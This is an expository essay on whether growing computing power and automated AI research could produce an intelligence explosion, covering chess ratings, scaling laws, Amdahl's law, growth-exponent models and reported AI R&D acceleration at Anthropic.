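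### A straight line in chess

In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten accepted that computing power had grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades, or some ten-billion-fold in all. But he wrote that this had not made anybody ten billion times happier, because people value computing power only for what they can do with it, and each doubling seems to improve things like health by a small amount.

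Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d higher than the other's, the stronger player can expect to take this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent of the available points. A lead of 200 raises this to 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 to 91 per cent. Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year. Both the hardware and the algorithms improved exponentially over the same period.

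Felten then applied this to Good's intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like chess, an exponential rise in the designer's intelligence brings only a linear rise in its design performance. The growth rate of intelligence would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and after a long time T, intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to T × log T. When T increases tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, intelligence would increase only about 15-fold. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" in machine design but said nobody could know for sure.

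### Looking one move further

A chess program looks ahead at possible positions and estimates how good each one is. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, there are 10,000 positions to examine after four moves and a million after six. In general, if there are b choices at each turn, a program that can examine N positions sees this many moves ahead:

log N / log b

Each tenfold increase in computing power lets a game-playing program look the same number of moves further ahead, which is one move if it has ten choices at each turn. If each extra move raises the program's rating by a similar amount, the rating rises linearly while computing power grows exponentially.

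Better programs reduce the work by ignoring unpromising moves. If a program needs to consider only three of the ten choices at each move, ten times the computing lets it look about two moves further instead of one, because each extra move still triples the work.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured the gains from extra computing power in chess and four other fields.

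| Field | Measure of results | Improvement from ten times the computing | Share of the variation in results that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | Average error in temperature, three days ahead | 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
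| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

A chess program with a 242-point Elo lead scores about 80 per cent of the available game points against the weaker program. Chess programs used about 38 per cent more computing power each year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years.

In weather forecasting, adding detail multiplies the computing required. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving each box's length, width and height produces eight times as many boxes. Forecasters also run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100. NOAA, the American weather agency, increased its computing power almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature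 forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

Meteorologists would like to use boxes one kilometre wide, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing. If the trend in Thompson and colleagues' data continued, that would reduce the error in three-day forecasts by only a little over 1°F. Even a small improvement can be worth paying for, though, since forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy by one estimate.

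The results for proteins and oil are much less reliable. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five models. Two of these were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods, so five data points are too few to separate the effects of the methods and the computing.

Researchers set out to study four oil companies but had good enough data only for BP. They estimated that BP's drilling success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing, because companies drill the easy sites first. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. By their estimates, this would have raised the success rate by about 230 percentage points, while harder sites would have lowered it by about 290. A success rate can only lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so these estimates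 can't hold over the whole period.

Correlation alone doesn't prove that more computing power causes better results, but Thompson and colleagues point out that engineers test this directly. NOAA, for example, can give a calculation two hours instead of one to find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Moore's law made much of the past improvement affordable by making computing cheaper. The researchers warn that if prices stopped falling, each further gain of 242 Elo points would cost ten times as much as the last.

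### A million times the computing

Language models also need far more computing for each improvement, but here researchers have a formula. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed a power law:

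loss = (constant / computing)^0.050

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reports that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, is proportional to the computing used in training raised to the power −0.050. Doubling the computing therefore reduces the loss by 3.4 per cent, and ten times the computing reduces it by 11 per cent. To halve the loss, developers need 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing. The relationship held while computing varied by a factor of about a hundred million, as long as the researchers chose the right model size and had enough text.

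Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, although they wrote that it must flatten before the loss reached zero. Even a perfect model can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. Later versions of the law therefore include a floor:

loss = floor + constant × computing^(−exponent)

Estimates of the exponent depend heavily on whether they account for the floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, the floor is 1 and the true exponent is 0.10. Ten times the computing power removes 21 per cent of the loss above the floor, but only 10 per cent of the total. A researcher who ignored the floor would estimate the exponent at slightly under 0.05. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can easily make exponents look less than half as large as they are.

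With an exponent of 0.10, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a thousand times as much computing power, rather than a million times. But the loss in the example still can't fall below 1, however much developers spend.

Another revision changed how developers use their computing power. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of it for larger models. With ten times the computing power, they would have made the model about 5.4 times as large and used 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but it performed better with the same amount of training computation because it learned from more text. Barkeshli and colleagues traced the disagreement largely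 to whether researchers counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

Developers may also be able to improve the exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites work by Sorscher and colleagues, who beat the usual power law by choosing their training data more carefully. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a description of a particular range of experiments, because the exponent changes from one setting to another. Nobody has settled what determines the exponent. Some researchers had suggested that the power law arises because a few words in a language are very common and most are rare. But Barkeshli and colleagues still found power laws when they trained small models on random walks through a network, which have no such pattern.

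### When only part of the job gets faster

Even where computing power works extremely well, it may speed up only some of the work. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a job becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half becomes instantaneous, the whole job is only twice as fast. If 90 per cent of the job becomes instantaneous, the whole job is still only ten times as fast.

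*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, to agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all of them.

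| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (bundles of changes that a programmer saves together) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law gives the same 30 per cent increase if coding was about 36 per cent of the work on a release and became 2.8 times as fast. In that case, even instantaneous coding would increase releases by only 56 per cent. This calculation is a simplification, since developers who can code faster may choose to work on different things.

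Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low, so a developer with ten times as much code still needs people to review it and decide what to release.

More software also doesn't mean people use more of it. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the study covers, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't establish which. It also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger or smaller.

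*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. This gap between activity and output is even larger, but the figure isn't directly comparable with Demirer and colleagues' because theirs covers people who chose to adopt the tools.

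These bottlenecks may not last. MIT Sloan reports that researchers expect better AI to take over more of the later stages. Under Amdahl's law, most of the speedup would then come near the end. Making 50 per cent of a job instantaneous doubles its speed, while 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast and 99 per cent a hundred times as fast. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first half of the job would badly underestimate the effect of automating the last tenth.

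### The complexity brake

In "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that scientific understanding was the bottleneck to human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs new software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

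In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves describe a "complexity brake". They write that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Each discovery about the brain reveals more that people don't understand. A scan detailed enough to copy a brain would not avoid the problem, because engineers would still have to know how the parts work together. Allen and Greaves compare this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy.

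Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and the brain was too complicated. He argued that the brain can't be endlessly complicated, because its design has to fit into the human genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, and that about half of that describes the brain. This limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain. But short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, so the genome's size doesn't limit the work of explaining how an adult brain thinks.

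Kurzweil had a better answer on software. He cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who had studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that hardware isn't always the main source of progress, though a single problem can't establish that software in general improves this fast.

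AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves gave no comparable measures of progress in brain science or AI. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether slow progress would still be fast enough to reach the goal by 2045. Allen and Greaves also wrote that people couldn't create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but developers have since built models that hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems, mostly by training large networks on text. As with speech recognition, they did this without first working out how people do it. Allen and Greaves' forecast for 2045 could still prove correct, but their premise about cognition no longer supports it.

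### Does the scale decide the answer?

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear gain in Elo could be an exponential gain in chess skill. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), he agreed that the ratings are consistent with this. He described an alternative rating, "ExpElo", equal to a fixed number raised to the power of the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts the same game results as Elo, but from the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference. Chess programs improved exponentially on this scale.

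How strong the diminishing returns appear depends on how results are measured. With ten times the computing power, a game-playing program scores about 80 per cent of the points against its former self, which is odds of four to one. With a hundred times the computing power, the odds are about sixteen to one. Measured by odds, playing strength grows roughly as computing power to the 0.6. Doubling the computing power improves the odds by about half, which does not look like a poor return.

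Felten defended Elo as the more natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are an even 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for ranking people, but they don't show how much a given gain matters. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that chess results can show only which players are better, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct" for chess, but replied that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures that an image-recognition program gets wrong.

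The weather figures are better evidence of diminishing returns than the chess ratings, because people plan around temperature in degrees, whereas Elo is a logarithmic scale. A language model's loss is also logarithmic. If it halves from 3 to 1.5, using natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 5 to 22 per cent. Most users care about the work a model can do, not about either number, and the length of the tasks that models complete has risen steeply while their loss has fallen slowly.

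Steady progress can also have sudden consequences when it passes a threshold. A chess program that starts 400 rating points below the world champion can expect to score 9 per cent in games between them. If it gains 50 rating points a year, it draws level after eight years and scores 91 per cent after sixteen. The champion goes from winning easily to losing most games, although the program improves at the same rate throughout. By July 2021 the strongest program had a rating of 3,547, according to Thompson and colleagues. The highest human rating had been Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. With a rating 665 points lower, Carlsen could expect to score about 2 per cent against the program.

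Near-perfect chess makes very little difference to human life, so Felten didn't regard the steady improvement of chess programs as a singularity. But a program that passed the best human researchers at the same steady pace would matter much more, even if its progress looked like a straight line on some scale.

Felten also expected chess programs' ratings to level off soon, because no program can do better than perfect play. Suppose a program makes one wrong move in every hundred and each game lasts fifty moves. It should play roughly half its games without a mistake and draw those even against a perfect opponent. If it loses all the others, it still takes 25 per cent of the points, which puts it no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten used research by the computer scientist Ken Regan to put the ceiling at around 3,600. One reader, a correspondence chess master, thought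 AlphaZero's new style of play had already refuted the idea that programs were near perfection. Either way, chess programs had passed every human champion long before they came close to the ceiling.

### Better algorithms

Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. If anybody had known how to write such a program, it could have replaced almost all the hardware that Deep Blue needed to beat him.

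This is hard to reconcile with Thompson and colleagues' finding that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings. The likely explanation is that programs and computers improved over the same years, so the statistical fit includes some of the gains from better programs in the effect of computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say their figures include the new algorithms needed to use the extra computing power. Deep Blue's designers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, somewhat less than the 242 in the fit.

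Better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would be equivalent to a millionfold increase in computing after about thirteen years. A forecaster therefore can't use Kaplan and colleagues' exponent alone to predict when a model will reach a particular loss. The date also depends on how much developers will spend and how fast their methods will improve.

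Better algorithms don't remove the diminishing returns that Felten described, because his straight line already includes their contribution. Chess programs gained 50 points a year while hardware and software both improved exponentially, and they would have gained less with only one of the two. Algorithms would have to improve faster than they did before to bend the line upwards.

In Go, for example, computing power explains only about half of the variation in results. Results jumped after programs began in 2006 to use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible games from a position and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. Neural networks brought another jump about a decade later. Even Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search, didn't expect that second jump so soon.

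## Can anyone forecast machines that improve themselves?

Nobody can yet predict when self-improving machines would bring about a singularity, or whether they would. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the outcome depends mainly on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Economists express this as an exponent. If it is slightly below 1, progress gradually slows, and if it is slightly above 1, progress keeps accelerating. The estimates published in 2026 are consistent with both outcomes, and most of the data behind the latest ones come from the companies that build the AI systems.

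### The premises

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the premise that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. This is nearly true by definition, but an explosion requires more. Somebody must build the first machine, set it to work on its successor, and give it the time and equipment it needs. Each successor must then be able to design a better machine, and the improvements must not shrink so fast that they add up to very little. Good largely took these conditions for granted.

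The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing steps explicit in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He uses "AI" for human-level artificial intelligence, "AI+" for anything more intelligent, and "AI++" for a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after it, and AI++ soon after that. Each premise comes with the condition that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

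For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that engineers will reach human level by a method they can extend, such as training larger networks. If they got there only by copying a human brain exactly, they might not know how to go further. For the step from AI+ to AI++, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

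If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the machines are almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. If each percentage gain is instead nine tenths of the last (10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on), every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but their intelligence never passes 2.7 times the starting level.

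Chalmers offers some evidence that small differences in ability matter a great deal. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer even though the difference between him and an average person is fairly small on the scale of possible minds. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that such an observation covers a single step at a single time, so it can't show that the hundredth step will yield as much as the first.

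Thorstad mainly objects that believers in a singularity assume a long period of accelerating growth without enough evidence. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so good ideas become harder to find. One slow step can hold up a whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and chip factories need energy and capital. Finally, intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources put into it, as chess ratings do.

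*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists Thorstad among several sceptics and mentions another doubt about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice. A machine might be far better than people at designing machines and still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial.

Thorstad's reasons are more convincing against endless growth than against a short burst. All growth eventually meets a physical limit, but we can't tell from that whether the limit is twice the human level or a million times it. Chalmers's argument is no better as a forecast, because he takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He could be right even if nothing happens until 2200.

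### One exponent

The disagreement between Chalmers and Thorstad fits into a short equation:

dA/dt = 0.1 × A^p

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and p is a constant. If A rises by 1 per cent, the speed of improvement rises by about p per cent. Since A starts at 1, it grows by about 10 per cent in the first period whatever the value of p.

| Periods | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
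|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

When p is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before, and growth is exponential. When p is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, so A keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. When p is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 periods.

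With most forecasts, a small error in the data causes a small error in the date. If somebody overestimates a ship's speed by 5 per cent, the ship arrives a little later than forecast. But the formula here becomes infinite after 10/(p − 1) periods if p is more than 1. A forecaster who puts p at 1.1, give or take 0.05, has to allow for any date between 67 and 200 periods away. If the uncertainty is 0.15 either way, the formula could become infinite after as few as 40 periods, or it might never do so.

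Watching the early growth doesn't help much either. After ten periods the three curves are within about 6 per cent of the exponential, and most of the difference appears near the end, as with von Foerster's hyperbola.

The real p also changes over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts", in which p is above 1 for a while and then falls. If a model needs two computing processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that one free only halves the total cost. Some processes are also near a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

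The time each generation takes also matters, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equation assumes that improvements feed back into research at once. If every round instead takes at least three months, as a large training run can, infinitely many rounds would take forever. Growth could still become extremely fast, but it would never become infinite.

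### From Moore's law to machine researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, is the best-known evidence that they are. It estimated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in chips would have slowed. Sceptics such as Thorstad cite this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

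But the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times over the same period, so the 18-fold increase in researchers works out to only about 14 per cent more for each doubling. In the growth equation, p is then about 0.8 if the number of researchers is fixed. If chips did all the research, and twice as many transistors meant twice as many researchers, p would be about 1.8. The same record therefore suggests a slowdown with human researchers but an explosion with fully automated ones.

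Transistors don't do research, and other fields look much worse. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, in the American economy as a whole, ideas have become harder to find so quickly that p would stay far below 1 even if the number of researchers grew in step with technology. The prospects for a singularity depend on which of these cases AI research resembles.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, try to answer this for AI software. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They assume that AI does all the research, with the amount of computing held roughly constant, so that the machine workforce grows in proportion to A. Then

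p = 1 + λ − β

where λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, the ratio of λ to β, is greater than 1.

AI could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. They divide the first figure by the second to get 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty. This assumes that an AI researcher as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

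Chan and colleagues take r from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. Averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 give a p of 1.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and the formula reaches infinity less than two months later. Chan and colleagues don't believe the infinite result, because computers can only run so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

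Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r span a much wider range than their central values. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values below 1. When β is about 1, p is about equal to r. In that case, the growth equation gives an A of only 24 after 100 periods with the lowest value, 0.38, while A becomes infinite in less than five periods with the highest, 3.21.

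The average λ is also suspiciously high. It would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. One likely reason is that computing power grew very quickly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from extra computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards, but they also list possible errors in the other direction, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run.

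Even a correct estimate of r would not be enough to predict the date. Suppose r stays at about 1.39 but λ is only 0.5, because researchers get in each other's way. Progress still accelerates, but it takes almost four years to become ten times as fast.

Computing power may be the tightest bottleneck. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if researchers have to run larger experiments as their models grow, but it might if small experiments can teach them enough. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows which is true, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

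*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition.

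### Nine per cent or fifteen?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. In their model, p is the sum of two effects. The first is that existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable, which in turn helps it find better algorithms.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports about AI coding agents. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

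The 15 per cent threshold comes from two other estimates. One is that capability rises by about 6.5 index points for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The other is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1 and the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

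However, Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent is enough. Another estimate they cite, that the largest training runs grow 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the threshold is higher.

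The conclusion that AI is below the threshold therefore depends on which published estimate one picks. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Inside Anthropic

AI companies have better data than outsiders, and Anthropic has published the most. Chan and colleagues cite its figures showing that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. Anthropic used its own models to rate that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in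 productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public and that nobody had audited its figures.

AI can do a large share of the work without greatly increasing its speed. Anthropic wrote in its August public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for signs of an intelligence explosion and judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat.

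Newer evidence points the other way. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

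| Measure of AI's effect at Anthropic | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code written by AI, May 2026 | Over 80% | Self-reported |
| Research and development led by AI, August 2026 | 26% | Self-reported, rated by Anthropic's models |
| Code produced per engineer | 8 times as much | Self-reported |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | 12 times as high | Informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence |
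| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's calculation from Anthropic's data |
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast | METR's judgement |

The measures furthest from actual progress give the largest multiples. An engineer who feels twelve times as productive may still have to wait for the same experiments as everyone else. METR had already objected in May to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of its sample size and partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions (METR, 2026).

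METR had access to scores for unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure in the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. The newer scores also help address the suggestion in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that a sudden jump in scores in the spring might come from one unusually large model and soon fade. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration.

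This makes Anthropic's August statement look less solid. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the risk report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

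METR's finding still has weaknesses. Its benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but says the removed details could help other companies go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

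Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, p may still be below 1. A one-off gain from better research tools would raise the constant in the growth equation from 0.1 to 0.2 without changing p. If p is 0.9, A would then reach about 59,000 after 100 periods instead of about 1,000, but its percentage growth rate would still fall throughout. A year of faster progress looks much the same whether the constant has jumped or p has risen above 1. Observers could tell these apart only if the pace kept climbing while staff and computing stayed fixed, and Anthropic has no plans to hold either fixed.

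METR reported seeing no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that people still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

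Well-informed people had not expected such rapid progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team was surprised, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes a short and disputed trend will continue as AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them, which is the hardest change to predict.

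### Is the attempt hopeless in principle?

Some philosophers think better data could never solve the problem. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who worked out today a discovery expected in 2040 would have made the discovery today. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought this held for calculating machines as well as people, which would mean that an ultraintelligent machine could not foresee its own discoveries either, and that Vinge's prediction horizon would apply to it too.

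Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but it doesn't obviously rule out predicting the rate of discovery. In 1975 Gordon Moore could forecast how many transistors a chip would hold ten years later without knowing how engineers would fit them in. An estimate of p is also a forecast about rate. But p depends on how hard the undiscovered ideas will be to find, and past ideas are only a rough guide to that. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise value of p, but not to refuse to estimate it.

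In 2026 the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi used a similar point to reject AI forecasts altogether. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes her from a video by the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. Hattiangadi says that predictions of machines smarter than people by 2030 assume that machines will soon build better machines. But she argues that nobody can say exactly what operations this would require, because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people. If anybody did, she says, they would have built it. She concludes that the prediction is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

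Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replies that nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so it would equally dismiss concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists would also have no rational basis for forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from technology that nobody has invented. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right, and Szilard and Einstein were not justified in warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, because nobody had built one.

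Häggström's reply shows that the argument is not a good reason to ignore the risk. Hattiangadi's premise is also doubtful, because engineers don't need to know in advance which operations will produce a superhuman result. AlphaGo's programmers couldn't have beaten Lee Sedol themselves or listed the moves that would beat him, but they built a program that learned how.

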